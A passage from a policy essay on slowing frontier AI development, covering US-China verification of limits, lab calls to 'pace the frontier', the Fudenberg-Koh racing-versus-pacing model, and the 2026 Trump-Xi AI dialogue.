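An agreement with China would give Washington another reason to carry out its threats to withdraw support. If an American lab broke the agreed limit and kept its federal support, China could abandon the agreement, so Washington would risk losing it by backing down. Beijing would face the same pressure over its own labs. Neither government could credibly promise to keep to a limit unless it could make its companies obey.

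Limits on large data centers would probably be the easiest to check, because these centers need a lot of chips and electricity. Inspectors would also have to look abroad, since Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries. Limits on what models can do would be much harder to verify, because evaluators still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities.

### The calls to slow down

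By the summer of 2026, many people inside the labs wanted governments to prepare for a limit on AI development. A July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked Washington to support international work on the technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It said that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. At least 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures.

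Dario Amodei (2026) went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry had to slow the improvement of its models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He still thought that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, so he asked for a slower race in which American companies stayed involved.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was making the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A pause could help a leader keep its customers by preventing competitors from releasing anything better. That is a reason to have someone else set the pace, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

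In early December, Mowshowitz analyzed the principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay. They include outside testing, evaluators embedded in the labs and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A domestic speed limit would make American labs easier to compare and replace. It would also make US officials more anxious about their country's lead unless China adopted one too.

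Chinese scholars have noticed this condition. An analysis from Fudan University interprets an earlier Anthropic report to mean that a pause by one lab would achieve little, and that a useful pause would have to be verified and include both countries. It also treats the company's safety work as long-term positioning, so its readers in Beijing may suspect a commercial motive.

### When both sides would rather slow down

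In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied when competitors would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

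Each company earns more as its own AI improves, at a rate α, and less as its rival's improves, at a rate β. The result depends on the "effective hazard," a single number that summarizes how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and the companies cannot keep pacing each other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.
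- Between the two, either can last.

The lower cutoff is what the companies gain by speeding up together. The upper cutoff is what a company loses if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. That loss is larger than the joint gain, so between the two cutoffs both companies would be better off pacing, but neither wants to go first.

One of their examples shows how this happens. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For every unit of profit they make at the start, two evenly matched companies would each earn 0.40 by pacing together and about 0.34 by racing. But a company with a slight lead would earn 0.3396 if it slowed down against a determined racer and sped up again once the rival caught up, and 0.3448 if it raced all along, a tiny difference that is still enough to keep it racing.

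Better safety research can change the outcome. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of safety. When g is 0.5, the hazard is below both cutoffs, so the companies race. If better research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The hazard is then above both, and pacing becomes the stable choice. Governments could encourage restraint by paying for safety research, even before they agree on a limit.

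Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's progress only when a model is released. If the delay is six months and g is 0.5, a cheating company can gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival finds out. When the risk is moderate, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten it.

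Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, and they say only that the results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. In some ways, governments should find it easier to slow down. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, whereas a government should also count the harm to its citizens, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting such losses would make pacing easier to sustain.

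But military rivalry could make trust more important. If each country cared almost entirely about who was ahead, β would be nearly as large as α. With α at 2, β at 1.9 and g at 0.5, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.05 while the upper one stayed at 1. Both countries would then benefit from pacing even if the risk were small, but across the wide range between these cutoffs, each would keep racing if it expected the other to race. This is an inference from the formula, and real governments have more choices than the model includes.

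In the model's main pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader slows or pauses. American officials who want to stay ahead would see that as defeat. A real agreement might instead preserve some of the gap by giving each country a different limit, but China would have less reason to accept it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

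The two sides have yet to explain how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such details matter, as Australia found when OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to the wrong inbox.

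Bessent said in New York on November 10 that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would make a later limit easier to check, but exchanging methods doesn't require either side to test anything or share the results.

In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day, Bessent announced that the two countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" and later said it covered the launch of any "major military operation," which is much narrower. Both versions restrict how armies use AI without slowing its development,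 so L does not change.

The Cairo Review expects the talks to do more to manage crises than to limit the race. Washington worries that cooperating on safety will give China American technology, and Beijing worries that American safety rules are a way to hold it back. The essay suggests a narrow agenda, including reporting incidents, protecting model weights and giving notice before releasing models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. It also praises a proposal by OpenAI's Chris Lehane for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors from such a body could check whether both countries were complying with a limit, if both let them into their most valuable labs.

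America's treatment of its own labs affects these talks. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments stand in the way of national security. They might interpret a penalty for careless testing differently, since it would show that Washington would slow a leading lab for safety's sake. Such a penalty would probably do more to convince Beijing of this than another joint statement.

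### The case against restraint

Many people think any limit on American labs would help China. On this view, Xi gives up little by appealing for human control, because a country that is behind always gains when the leader slows down. China could sign an agreement, keep training models in secret and overtake the United States before anyone noticed. The United States would find it harder to cheat because American companies publish more and face a freer press.

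This is a serious objection to an agreement that nobody can check. It also explains why supporters of export controls see them as a better way to protect the lead. Controls could make a unilateral threat more believable, because if they left China several years behind, US officials could punish a careless lab and lose a few weeks without giving up the lead. They would not need Beijing's consent. But controls also give China more reason to see American safety policy as an attempt to contain it, which could make an agreement less likely.

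The objection is much weaker if the government withdraws support from only one lab. It could move its contracts and compute support to other American labs, so the country would not have to slow down along with the punished lab. If the move set the country back by three weeks, it would lose about a tenth of a seven-month lead.

Moving support would do more harm if foreign customers lost confidence in American AI altogether. In June 2026, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a suspected way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review warns that such improvised interventions make open Chinese models more attractive abroad, because no official in Washington can switch them off. Officials could limit this damage by announcing the rules in advance and, where possible, withdrawing federal contracts but letting the lab keep serving its other customers.
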